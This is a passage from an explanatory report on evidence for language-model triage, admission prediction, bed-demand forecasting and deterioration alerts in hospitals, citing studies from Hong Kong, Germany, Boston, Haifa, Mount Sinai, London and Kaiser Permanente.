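The model chose the nurses' agreed level for 54.2% of patients without retrieval and 80.2% with it. Wong and Wong also grouped the levels into three bands (levels 1 and 2, level 3, and levels 4 and 5) to separate serious errors from small ones. By this measure, the model over-triaged 68 patients and under-triaged 4 without retrieval, compared with 30 and 3 with it. Almost all of the gain came from rating fewer patients too urgent, which would mostly help a crowded department by shortening the urgent queue.

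Many triage studies summarise such results with quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of levels match perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa counts each disagreement as the square of the distance between the two levels, so confusing level 2 with level 4 counts four times as much as confusing 2 with 3. It weights under-triage and over-triage equally, although they are not equally bad. Retrieval raised weighted kappa from 0.801 to 0.902, about the same as the 0.887 between the nurses.

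Wong and Wong also checked the triage levels against what later happened to 226 of the patients. Of the 130 whose illness took a severe course, the model with retrieval identified 124 and the nurses who had originally triaged them identified 117. This is encouraging, but "severe" covers more than half of the patients, a much wider group than the critically ill. The past cases also came from the same hospital as the test cases, so the model probably picked up local habits from them, and another hospital would need its own store of cases.

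The choice of model seems to have mattered less. In a pilot, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3, and the researchers chose DeepSeek-V3 mainly because it was cheap and easy to access.

### Triage levels on thousands of real records

In an early study of real records, *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults*, Williams, Zack and colleagues (2024) gave a model 10,000 pairs of emergency patients from San Francisco. It picked the more urgent patient 89% of the time, and physicians did about as well on a sample of 500 pairs. Accuracy on pairs is much like AUROC, and many pairs are easy to rank. A triage nurse, by contrast, sees one patient at a time and has to choose among five levels.

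The models have done worse on that harder task. Benning and colleagues studied 16,107 consecutive adults who walked into a German university emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. They gave 16 language models the complaint, vital signs and other details that nurses had recorded, and compared the resulting ESI levels with the nurses' own. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only a prompt that took the model through the triage decision step by step came near the top of that range, and the prompting approach mattered more than the model's design or size. Output varied substantially between runs in 23% of cases.

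All 16 models also did badly at deciding whether a patient should go to the emergency department or to the urgent-care practice next door, with kappa never above 0.30. This decision may affect crowding more than the triage level does, because it determines who enters the department.

Nurses mis-triage many patients, as the Kaiser Permanente records showed, so the model may have been right in some of the German cases where it disagreed with the nurse. A model that copied nurses perfectly would also copy their mistakes. The Hong Kong design avoids much of this problem because experts reviewed each case and the researchers then checked outcomes, but it is too laborious for 16,000 patients.

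Heerschap and colleagues tested a prompted language model for triage, with and without added rules, on 10,030 American emergency records.

| | Prompted model | With added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Same ESI level as the record | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Less urgent than the record | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| More urgent than the record | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level-1 patients given a less urgent level | 67.1% | 85.1% |
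| Repeated runs giving the most common level | 85% | 100% |

The version with rules always gave the same patient the same ESI level, but it was wrong more often. It would score higher on a test of reliability alone, yet it placed 45.1% of level-1 patients at level 3, 4 or 5, compared with 1.9% for the plain prompted model. Both versions under-triaged sudden neurological problems, such as possible strokes, about twice as often as other complaints.

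This seems to conflict with the German and Hong Kong results, in which structured prompts and written guidelines helped. The most likely explanation is that the details of the rules matter more than whether a tool has any. If so, a hospital would have to test its exact combination of model, prompt and rules on its own patients, and retest it whenever any of the three changed.

### The Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess study

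*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of a language model on emergency patients, compared OpenAI's o1 model with doctors at diagnosis. *Science* published the study in April 2026. It did not involve assigning triage levels, though many news reports described it as a triage trial.

The researchers randomly selected patients who had come to the Beth Israel Deaconess emergency department in Boston over two weeks and been admitted to general medicine or intensive care. They took the text of each patient's record at three points: triage, assessment by an emergency doctor, and admission. At each point, two models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, and two experienced internal-medicine doctors each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing whether a doctor or a model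 had written them, and said they couldn't tell for more than 80% of the lists.

Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* gives the published results for 76 patients. Using only the triage record, o1 named the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67% of cases (about 51 patients), compared with 55% (about 42) and 50% (about 38) for the two doctors. By admission, o1 had reached 82% and the doctors 79% and 70%, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance.

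These are good results for a model that had no specialist training, and they come from real, untidy records. But they are weak evidence about triage. The triage record already included the nurse's urgency level, so the model was given the judgement that a triage tool would have to make. Every patient had been admitted, so the test did not include the people with sprains and sore throats whom a triage nurse must tell apart from the seriously ill. And a nurse can often choose the right level without a diagnosis. The woman with the fever, for example, needs prompt care whether she has pneumonia or a urinary infection that has spread to her blood.

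A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to what triage requires. Using 18 written teaching cases, the researchers measured what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on each list at the triage stage. The median for o1-preview, an early version of o1, was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or the doctors. The model's advantage in the study was in naming the right disease.

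The comparison doctors were also specialists in internal medicine rather than emergency medicine, and they worked from text alone, without seeing or questioning the patient. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, said in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) that the models are poor at gathering information from many sources, as a doctor does when examining a patient and phoning colleagues. He thinks their most obvious use is to watch for cases where a doctor may be going wrong.

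OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has since replaced it several times. Thomas Buckley, the study's joint first author, called it "kind of like ancient history", according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Outperformed Doctors at Diagnosing Real-World E.R. Patients*. Current models would probably score higher on the same records, but a higher score would not show whether giving a busy doctor the model's diagnosis changes what happens to the patient.

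### Advice for patients at home

People also ask chatbots whether to go to hospital. One structured test found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers, under-triaged 51.6% of true emergencies. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same written cases to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that retrieves medical literature, and it under-triaged 12.5%. Both tools recommended more care than needed in about two-thirds of the cases where the patient could have stayed at home. OpenEvidence missed no emergencies when the cases included measurements such as vital signs, but missed 25% without them, so much of the danger may come from lacking measurements that people can't take at home. These figures are not reliable estimates of the rates among real patients, partly because the 960 prompts were variations on only 30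 scenarios, so one badly handled scenario counts many times. The tools also couldn't get answers to follow-up questions, which could make them look worse than they would in conversation. But clinicians write such cases clearly and include the relevant facts, which frightened patients often don't, and this could make the tools look better.

### What happened when doctors used one

Very little of this research has reached a working emergency department. Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Discharge*, surveyed 46 papers on language technology for emergency care. Only one collected its data alongside live care, and none reported routine use in an emergency department. They also warn that tests often use notes with information staff added after triage, which makes the models look more accurate than they would be at triage.

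The main exception is SHAKED, a system built on several language models that covers more than triage. The neurologist Shahar Shelly developed it at Rambam, a large hospital in Haifa, Israel. According to the ynet news article *משבץ מדומה לחשד להתעללות* (Hadar, 2026), it combines a patient's history and laboratory results, suggests diagnoses and treatment, and helps to prioritise scans. It also alerts doctors to patients who may soon get worse even though their vital signs looked acceptable at triage.

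A four-week trial of SHAKED, published in *Nature Medicine*, followed 1,138 patients in two emergency units working side by side, with the tool available to doctors in only one of them. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises the results. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations with specialists took 9.4 minutes less with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance.

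The safety result is reassuring for a first trial, but the numbers are small. One inappropriate output in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. If half of the patients were in the unit with the tool, a serious harm affecting one patient in 500 would have had about a one-in-three chance of not occurring in the trial. The simultaneous control group makes the trial better than the before-and-after studies of TriageGO, but it had only two units, so differences between their staff or patients could hide or imitate an effect.

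Use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. Yesil attributes this to tiredness, because each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 29% chance after four hours and about a 10% chance after eight. But tiredness within shifts can't on its own explain a decline over weeks, since shifts were presumably no longer in the fourth week than in the first. Novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which cases the tool helped with. The odds that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were choosing when to use it rather than giving up on it.

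Low use also makes a benefit harder to detect. If doctors ignored the tool for half of their patients, a saving of 20 minutes for each patient they used it on would average 10 minutes across all patients. The unchanged length of stay shows that SHAKED's advice, offered in this way, did not speed up the department, but it doesn't prove that the advice was useless.

Shelly told Hadar in July 2026 that the system had already cut the time to admission by an hour and specialist consultations by 25 minutes. The controlled trial found nothing close to these gains and is better evidence, though Shelly's figures may come from a later period or a different group of patients.

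Use of AI tools can also decline outside triage. *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which outpatient clinicians opened 21.5% of a tool's chart summaries in the first month and 10.5% in the third. The tool saved them about a second per patient. By contrast, *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that more than half of the clinicians used at least weekly over five months. It was built into a European hospital's record system, mainly for finding information and drafting notes. Doctors seem to keep using software that removes work they already have to do, but a second opinion that they must stop to read often adds work.

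Rambam was still using SHAKED in October 2026. By then Shelly was worried about the opposite problem, that doctors who rely on such a system for years will lose the ability to decide without it. He compared them to drivers who depend on a navigation app, and proposed that the software leave one step of the reasoning for the doctor to complete, according to *בני אדם טועים יותר* (Shahaf, 2026), which ynet published in partnership with the hospital. This might protect doctors' skills, but it would also require more effort late in a shift, when they were already least likely to open the software.

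## Predicting admissions and forecasting bed demand

Triage tools mainly change the order in which staff see patients, so they do little for someone whom a doctor has examined and who needs a ward bed. To get that bed ready sooner, hospitals have tried two kinds of prediction. An admission prediction estimates the chance that one patient will have to stay. A bed-demand forecast estimates how many beds emergency patients will need in total over the next few hours. The same model can produce both, and its totals can be useful to bed managers even when its predictions for individual patients are too inaccurate to justify reserving a bed.

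### Nurses against a model at Mount Sinai

The New York admission model, which Nover and colleagues tested at six Mount Sinai Health System hospitals, uses the patient's earlier records and what staff know at the end of triage. It averages the estimates of two models, XGBoost and Bio-Clinical BERT. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. It uses age, sex, race, vital signs, main complaint, ESI level, past diagnoses, and counts of earlier emergency visits and hospital stays. Bio-Clinical BERT, a language model trained on medical text, uses the nurse's free-text note.

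In September and October 2024, 574 triage nurses recorded at the end of each triage whether they expected the patient to be admitted. The researchers compared these yes-or-no predictions with the model's for the same 46,912 visits.

| | Nurses | Model, 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| Sensitivity | 64.8% | 70.8% |
| Specificity | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| PPV | 52.2% | 60.6% |

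Of the 9,123 patients whom doctors admitted, the model predicted admission for 6,455 and the nurses for about 5,900. The model also wrongly predicted admission for about 1,200 fewer patients than the nurses did.

Accuracy is the least informative row. Doctors did not admit 80.6% of these patients, so a rule that predicted "no admission" for everybody would have been only a point less accurate than the nurses. *Accuracy of Triage Nurses in Predicting Patient Admissions* reports a similar problem in Ontario, where nurses were right 85.8% of the time but identified only 30 to 40% of the patients who needed to stay.

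Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not improve accuracy. At a 50% threshold, the model alone was 86.7% accurate and the combination 86.2%. This is limited evidence against nurses' judgement, because the model already uses the nurse's ESI level and triage note. The method of combining the predictions was also crude. It treated the nurse's answer as a vote and ignored the nurse's confidence, although Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses outperformed a scoring tool when they felt confident that a patient would be admitted.

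At the 30% threshold, about 39 of every 100 beds reserved on the model's word would be held for people who go home or stay only for observation in the emergency department. If each of those beds stood empty for four hours, the hospital would lose 156 bed-hours, the equivalent of six and a half beds for a whole day. A higher threshold wastes fewer beds but finds fewer patients:

| Threshold | Admitted patients flagged | False flags | PPV | Sensitivity |
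|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6,455 | 4,195 | 60.6% | 70.8% |
| 50% | 4,137 | 1,230 | 77.1% | 45.3% |
| 70% | 1,938 | 255 | 88.4% | 21.2% |
| 90% | 354 | 14 | 96.2% | 3.9% |

Over two months at six hospitals, the 30% threshold produced an average of between 11 and 12 false flags per hospital per day. The 70% threshold produced an average of less than one false flag and about five correct flags per hospital per day.

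Nobody acted on the predictions, so the study did not test whether they shorten waits. The researchers also did not measure bed use, staffing or costs. Nover calls the idea "a reservation of sorts" in Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*. According to Health Tech World's *AI could help emergency rooms predict admissions and guide care, study finds*, the next phase is to use the model live and measure boarding times.

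A different algorithm would probably not raise the accuracy much. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Hospital Admission at Emergency Department Triage*, Dave, Robert and colleagues (2026) trained several on stored records from two Montreal hospitals. XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.86, and logistic regression, a much older method that adds up weighted risk factors, reached 0.84. All these models are probably limited by how little anyone knows about a patient in the first ten minutes. The researchers excluded about one visit in six, mostly because the patient left without seeing a doctor, moved to another hospital or had some other unusual outcome. Live software would have to make predictions for these patients too, since nobody knows at triage who will leave, but the results held up when the researchers counted such visits in other ways.

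### Requesting a bed before the doctor decides

Hospital staff normally start preparing a ward bed only after a doctor decides to admit the patient. They have to choose the bed, find a team to take over and arrange the move. In *Using Hospital Admission Predictions at Triage for Improving Patient Length of Stay*, Chen, Argon and colleagues (2022) studied what would happen if the emergency department requested the bed at triage, so that staff could prepare it while the patient was still having tests. They estimated that this overlap would save about two hours for each correct request at a large teaching hospital in the south-eastern United States.

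A false request costs less time than trust. Ward staff prepare for a patient who never comes, and after a few of these they may stop hurrying. An emergency physician on the research team thought it reasonable to require ten correct requests for every false one. This judgement is enough to set a threshold. If *p* is the chance of admission and a false request does as much harm as ten correct ones do good, a request is worth making when

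*p* ≥ 10 × (1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be at least 10/11, or about 91%. The rule is cautious. At Mount Sinai, a 90% threshold found fewer than 4% of admissions, about one patient per hospital per day. Chen and colleagues treated 91% as a starting point and also tried thresholds down to 69%.

One study used a computer simulation of a hospital to test requesting beds early for emergency patients likely to be admitted. The simulation was based on the hospital's 2012 records, when about 184 patients a day came to the emergency department and stayed an average of 356 minutes. Early requests were limited to patients at Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels 1 and 2, because including the others made the results worse. With one false request a day, the average stay fell by about 5 minutes across all patients and by about 10 minutes for those admitted. With three false requests a day, the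 average for all patients fell by nearly 10 minutes. Requesting a bed for everybody would have cut it by 38 minutes but produced 66 false requests a day.

The prediction model contributed only part of this gain. A rule that used no model and requested beds for every level-1 and level-2 patient during a few busy afternoon hours came fairly close to the same gain. The best policy lowered the threshold when the department was crowded, but on ordinary days it beat a fixed threshold by two minutes at most.

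The benefit was much larger in a simulated six-week outbreak. With no early requests, the average stay over the whole 18-week simulation was 543 minutes. It fell to about 500 minutes with one false request a day and to less than 460 with three, if the threshold moved with crowding. But in this scenario Chen and colleagues had also raised the number of inpatient beds from between 310 and 350 to 400. They note that early requests would have made no difference without the extra beds. An early request can only shorten the time it takes to prepare a bed that is already free.

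All these savings also depend on Chen and colleagues' assumption that ward staff would prepare a bed as fast for a patient who might be admitted as for one already waiting in a corridor. Nobody could check this, because the hospital had no records of early requests. The team ran a pilot there to see whether early requests were feasible, but the reductions in length of stay all come from the simulation.

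### Predictions that staff could see but not act on

Staff at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands had live admission predictions for four months but made little use of them. *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* summarises the evaluation, which Raven, de Hond and colleagues published in 2026. A dashboard showed each patient's chance of admission, updated every five minutes. The predictions were accurate and well calibrated, but of the 25 doctors and nurses who answered a survey, about half rarely used the tool and 17% never did.

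Some of the reasons were mundane, such as having to open the dashboard separately from the patient record at the start of each shift. A more serious problem was that a high probability of admission triggered no action, such as reserving a bed or alerting a ward. Nurses could see the prediction's value for planning but had no authority to admit, while doctors had the authority but usually waited for test results or a specialist's agreement. The hospital had no central bed coordinator with authority to act, and the receiving departments were often full anyway. The clinicians had asked for a tool without fixed rules or required actions, which is understandable in a busy department, but this left the predictions with no practical use.

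The share of patients who stayed more than four hours rose from 19.8% to 26.1% during the Leiden trial. The tool probably didn't cause the increase, because few people used it, the mix of patients had changed, and an adjusted analysis found no link. After trying the dashboard, staff were less inclined to think such a tool could help their daily work, and less worried about AI replacing them.

*Real-Time Performance of a Machine-Learning Model for Admission Prediction*, by Ryu, Qian and colleagues, describes a risk score that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota displayed on the screen staff already used to view the department's patient list. The model's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.84 in development on stored records to 0.81 in live use with incomplete records. *Real-World Performance of Emergency Department Admission Prediction Ai Model*, by Ryu, Hinton and colleagues, later reported an AUROC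 between 0.81 and 0.86 at six Mayo emergency departments, including two at very small rural hospitals, with no decline over six months.

Mayo also set out to measure the effect on patients. MedPath's *A Study of Emergency Department AI Prediction Impact*, a registry entry, lists the study as completed but gives no results. Even with results, the main outcome would be hard to interpret, because the researchers planned to count every patient whom a special triage team saw and sent home as a prevented admission. Many of those patients would have gone home without the team or the model.

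In a trial at Mayo's Arizona hospital, researchers estimated which patients would need a bed within the emergency department and turned those estimates directly into the simple rule, mentioned earlier, for treating some patients in chairs. INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* reports that the 11-minute reduction came from a 13-week field trial with 11,015 patients, and that returns within 72 hours did not increase. Staff could apply the rule with the chairs they had, whereas in Leiden they needed a free ward bed.

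### From individual risks to a number of beds

Bed managers need to know how many beds to find, and rarely which patients will be admitted. Errors in individual predictions partly cancel out in the total. If 50 patients in a department each have a 20% chance of admission, about ten will need a bed, but a model with a 30% threshold would flag no one.

If one patient's admission doesn't affect another's, the expected number of admissions and its variance (a measure of how far the actual number is likely to stray) are simple sums of the individual probabilities:

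expected admissions = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

variance = *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)

For the 50 patients, the expected number of admissions is 10 and the variance is 8. The actual number typically differs from the forecast by about 2.8, the square root of the variance. The manager should therefore plan for about 7 to 13 beds, even though nobody can tell which patients will use them.

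*Towards Operational Intelligence* describes a forecasting system that King, Farrington and colleagues built with the bed managers of University College London Hospitals. The system first estimates each emergency department patient's chance of admission. Because staff learn more about patients as a visit goes on, the team trained 12 XGBoost models for different lengths of time since arrival. The earliest uses information such as age, arrival by ambulance and previous admissions. Later models can use blood results, requests for a specialist's opinion and how often staff have measured a patient's vital signs, since nurses check sicker patients more often. The AUROC rose from 0.82 on arrival to 0.90 for patients who had been there between 90 minutes and three hours.

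The system multiplies each patient's chance of admission by the chance that the admission will happen within the forecast window, since a patient admitted at midnight doesn't need a bed by 8 pm. It estimates the chance of admission within the window from how long recent patients waited, adjusting for the time the patient has already spent in the department, when they arrived and how busy the department was. It then adds an estimate of how many patients who have not yet arrived will need a bed within the window. It models their number with a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events, with an average that depends on the time of day, the season and whether it is a weekend.

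Here is how the calculation might go at 4 pm for a very small department with four patients and a four-hour window:

| Patient | Chance of admission | Chance it happens by 8 pm, if admitted | Chance of needing a bed by 8 pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| D | 20% | 25% | 5% |

The last column adds up to 1.22 expected admissions, with a variance of 0.59. If the number of additional patients who arrive and need a bed by 8 pm follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.8, the forecast rises to 2.02. The variance of a Poisson count equals its average, so the total variance is 1.39 and the typical error is about 1.2 beds. Across all the possible combinations, two beds would be enough on 69% of such afternoons, three on 89% and four on 97%, so a manager who planned for two beds based on the average alone would run short almost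 one time in three.

The assumption that admissions are independent is only roughly right. If doctors send more borderline patients home when the wards are full, many patients' chances of admission change together, and the true spread is wider than the formula gives. In London, the observed numbers still matched the predicted distributions closely, except that slightly more patients than expected moved to a ward within the prediction window.

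### How accurate the London forecasts were

The team tested the system on stored records covering 97 days, from 13 December 2019 to 18 March 2020. For the eight hours after 4 pm, its forecasts were wrong by an average of 4.0 admissions, or 17%, compared with 6.5, or 32%, for the hospital's usual method.

That method was a weak baseline. It took the average number of daily admissions over the previous six weeks and subtracted those that had already happened by 4 pm. A busy morning therefore lowered the forecast for the evening, although there is no reason to expect a quieter evening after one. An average of past admissions between 4 pm and midnight would have been a fairer comparison and might have narrowed the gap.

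The pandemic then changed how the department worked. Attendances fell sharply in late March 2020 and staff moved patients to wards quickly, but admission slowed again as numbers recovered. The signs that someone would need a bed stayed much the same. The estimates of how soon a patient would move to a ward became inaccurate, because they came from a period when the department admitted patients at a different speed. The system calculates the chance of admission and its timing in separate steps, so King and colleagues could see which step had failed and replace it. They began to re-estimate the timing from the most recent six weeks of data. They also retrained the admission models on data from November 2020 onwards, because the hospital opened a same-day emergency care service that winter to treat some patients without admitting them.

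With models trained on pandemic visits and the new timing step, the system's average error was 4.2 admissions, almost as low as before. But there were fewer admissions to predict, so this was now an error of 30%. The usual method, which adapts automatically because it uses a rolling six-week average, had an average error of 4.9 admissions. The system's advantage had therefore shrunk from 2.5 admissions to 0.7.

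### What managers did with the forecasts

The London system emailed its forecasts to bed managers at 6 am, noon, 4 pm and 10 pm, when they already had to report on capacity. Computer Weekly's *UCLH uses machine learning to cope with emergency beds demand* describes a later version that updates every 30 minutes and forecasts demand separately for departments such as surgery, cancer care and paediatrics. Separate forecasts are more useful because an adult with pneumonia can't be given a bed on a children's ward, but they are also less certain. If the whole hospital expects 24 patients, chance alone might move the number by about 5, or a fifth, while a department that expects 4 could easily get 2 or 6, a difference of half.

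Craig Wood, a clinical operations manager at the hospital, told Computer Weekly that the tool had allowed "targeted actions to free up beds in specific areas". He gave no figures for boarding, waits or cancelled operations. The developers thought the tool's benefits would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else going on in the hospital.

The UK government's *Faster treatments and support for health workers as AI tackles A&E bottlenecks* (2025) describes a tool, shared by many hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS), that forecasts how many people will come to accident and emergency (A&E) departments over the coming days and weeks. It uses past attendance, hospital admissions, the day of the week and the Met Office's temperature forecasts. This can help managers plan shifts, but it doesn't predict how many beds they will need, because most people who come to A&E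 go home without being admitted. A cold week might bring many patients with falls and coughs but few who need to stay, or the reverse.

In December 2025, 50 NHS organisations were using the tool, with 170 active users a month, an average of between three and four per organisation. The government announced that it was "speeding up treatment times for patients" but published no measure of its accuracy and no comparison of waiting times with and without it. National figures can't show whether the tool helped. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that 74.9% of A&E patients were admitted, transferred or discharged within four hours in 2025–26, up from a low of 70.8% in 2022–23. The recovery started well before the government's announcement. The National Audit Office considers the gains modest for the money spent and thinks further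 progress depends on managing the movement of patients through the whole hospital, including support for those who are ready to leave.

At least one hospital has reduced boarding by acting on a forecast. It stopped its surgical department from using some beds, and set the number according to predicted emergency admissions. This is a much stronger response than a dashboard or an email, but on a full day, each bed kept for an emergency patient can mean a postponed operation. A fair test would therefore have to count postponed operations as well as boarding.

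The number of beds to keep depends on how the hospital weighs those two harms. In the small department with four patients, if managers think leaving one patient without a bed is four times as bad as leaving one bed empty, they should keep enough beds to meet demand at least 80% of the time (4 ÷ (4 + 1)), which takes three beds. If they had to cancel someone's operation to keep the empty bed free, they might consider the two harms equally bad. The target would then fall to 50%, and two beds would be enough.

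## Alerts for patients who are getting worse on the ward

Nurses on general wards typically measure vital signs every four to eight hours, so a patient can decline for much of a night before anyone notices. Hospitals use deterioration alerts to shorten that delay, but staff have limited time to answer them, and each visit to a patient who turns out to be fine takes a nurse away from someone else.

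### From vital signs to a bedside visit

Staff can work out the simplest scores with just pen and paper. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) gives points for each vital sign according to how far it is from normal. Suppose the 72-year-old woman with fever and breathlessness is now on a ward with pneumonia. She gets 2 points for a breathing rate of 24, 2 for an oxygen saturation of 93%, and 1 each for a heart rate of 104 and a temperature of 38.4°C, for a total of 6. Hospitals commonly call for an urgent review at 5 points and an emergency response at 7.

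Machine-learning scores use much more of the record. One of the best documented is the Advance Alert Monitor at Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which Escobar (2020) describes in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. Its developers fitted a logistic regression to 649,418 hospital stays, including 19,153 in which the patient deteriorated. Every hour, the monitor uses a patient's laboratory results, vital signs, alertness, long-term illnesses and time in hospital to estimate the risk that the patient will die on the ward or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours.

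Suppose that at 2 am the woman's breathing rate reaches 28 breaths a minute, a blood test shows that her kidneys are failing, and her risk rises from 3% to 9%. Kaiser's threshold is 8%, so an alert goes to a specially trained nurse who monitors patients remotely. The remote nurse reads the woman's record and contacts a rapid-response nurse in the hospital, who has no regular patients. The rapid-response nurse assesses the woman and calls her doctor. The doctor may treat her on the ward, move her to intensive care before she collapses, or ask palliative-care specialists to see her urgently. The remote nurse keeps checking that staff follow the agreed steps.

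Kaiser hides the scores from ward staff to limit alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore alerts because so many are false.

### Setting the threshold by workload

At Kaiser's threshold, the model raises one new alert a day for every 35 patients and has a sensitivity of 49%. A lower threshold would catch more of the patients who deteriorate, but somebody has to answer the extra alerts. A hospital can work out roughly how many it can afford:

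alerts per day = staff hours available for alerts ÷ hours needed per alert

If rapid-response nurses can spend nine hours a day on alerts and each alert takes 45 minutes, they can answer 12 a day. With 300 patients on the wards, that is 4 alerts per 100 patients per day. The hospital can then run the model on past records and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the number of alerts within that limit.

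Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with standard statistical methods in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, using stored records from a 708-bed Korean hospital. Their score, VC-MAES, runs from 0 to 100 and predicts major adverse events, such as cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care, within six hours. The last column of the table shows how many alarms there would be each day if all 708 beds held ward patients.

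| How the threshold is chosen | Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Alarms per day in 708 beds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (Youden's index) | 15 | 78% | 1.2% | 19.2 | 136 |
| Workload limit | 29 | 59% | 2.9% | 6.4 | 45 |
| Best balance of sensitivity and PPV (F1 score) | 60 | 19% | 13.6% | 0.7 | 5 |

Youden's index gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, which produces a very large number of alarms because deterioration is so rare. The F1 score produces so few alarms that staff would miss four in five events. The workload threshold is a compromise between the two, and it gives about half an hour less warning than Youden's index.

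The reported PPVs are lower than those a nurse would see, because the researchers calculated them for each reading rather than each alarm. A patient who stays above the threshold all day produces many flagged readings but only one alarm. Jang and colleagues also took their acceptable range, 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days, from earlier studies and did not measure how long their own nurses needed to respond to an alarm. Several of the researchers work for AITRICS, the company that makes the score.

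### Six scores on the same patients

A more accurate score finds more sick patients for the same number of alerts. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 stays at the seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System between 2019 and 2023. In 4.6% of these stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. The researchers tested how well each score predicted that one of these events would happen within 24 hours.

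| Score | Type | AUROC | Median warning at the high-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Machine learning | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Commercial AI | 0.828 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Commercial AI | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points | 0.757 | 5 hours |

The researchers recorded a missed event as zero hours of warning, so a median of one hour means that for half of the patients who deteriorated, staff had an hour's warning or less, and often none.

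Hundreds of American hospitals have adopted the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with the record system they already use. At Yale it did worse than NEWS, which anyone can calculate for free. When the researchers set every score to about the same sensitivity as a NEWS of 5, the Epic index had the lowest share of correct flags, at 6.3%, compared with 17.3% for eCART.

For staff, the main difference between the scores is workload. At those thresholds, eCART would have detected 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS, out of more than 16,000. It would also have flagged 41,540 fewer patients, or between three and four fewer a day at each hospital. Compared with the Epic index, eCART would have detected 304 more deteriorations and flagged 47,710 fewer patients.

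Edelson and Churpek helped to develop eCART, so an independent comparison would be welcome. Rapid-response nurses at four of the hospitals also received alerts on mobile devices during the study. If they acted on a correct warning and the patient recovered on the ward, the warning would count as a false alarm, making the score that prompted the visit look less accurate than it was.

### Fewer deaths with Kaiser's staffed programme

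Kaiser switched its alerts on at 19 hospitals, a few at a time, between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar studied stays in which a patient crossed the alert threshold, comparing 15,487 at hospitals with the programme to 28,462 at hospitals that did not have it yet.

| | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days of crossing the threshold | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
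| Average stay of survivors | 6.5 days | 7.2 days |

Deaths were 23% lower before adjustment and 16% lower after adjustment for age, severity of illness, the general trend over time and other factors. Escobar estimates that the programme prevented 3 deaths per 1,000 eligible stays, or 520 a year. With about 153,000 eligible stays a year, 3 per 1,000 would be about 460.

This study is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison because hospitals with and without the alerts were treating patients at the same time. But Kaiser randomized only the order of the first three hospitals and scheduled the rest for practical reasons. Escobar also counted patients as alive if their 30-day follow-up was incomplete. Because all 19 hospitals had the alerts by the final month, counting patients this way probably made the alert group look slightly better. It can't account for much of the result, because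 an analysis of survival time that allowed for incomplete follow-up found a similar 17% reduction.

It is harder to say how the programme saved lives. The researchers found no clinically important change in how often staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often patients' resuscitation orders changed. Patients who crossed the threshold were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care, which improved their care but would not keep them alive. Admissions to intensive care fell by 9% among patients who set off an alert, but also by 6% among those who never did, so much of the fall may have had another cause. Escobar accepts that a broad change in the hospitals' culture could explain the better results.

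The study also checked whether alerts took attention from other patients. Deaths did not rise among patients who stayed below the threshold, though they went home very slightly later. Kaiser Permanente (2020) credits teamwork and redesigned procedures as well as the software. Smaller hospitals might struggle to copy these, because Kaiser had response nurses on duty around the clock and shared its remote nurses among 21 hospitals.

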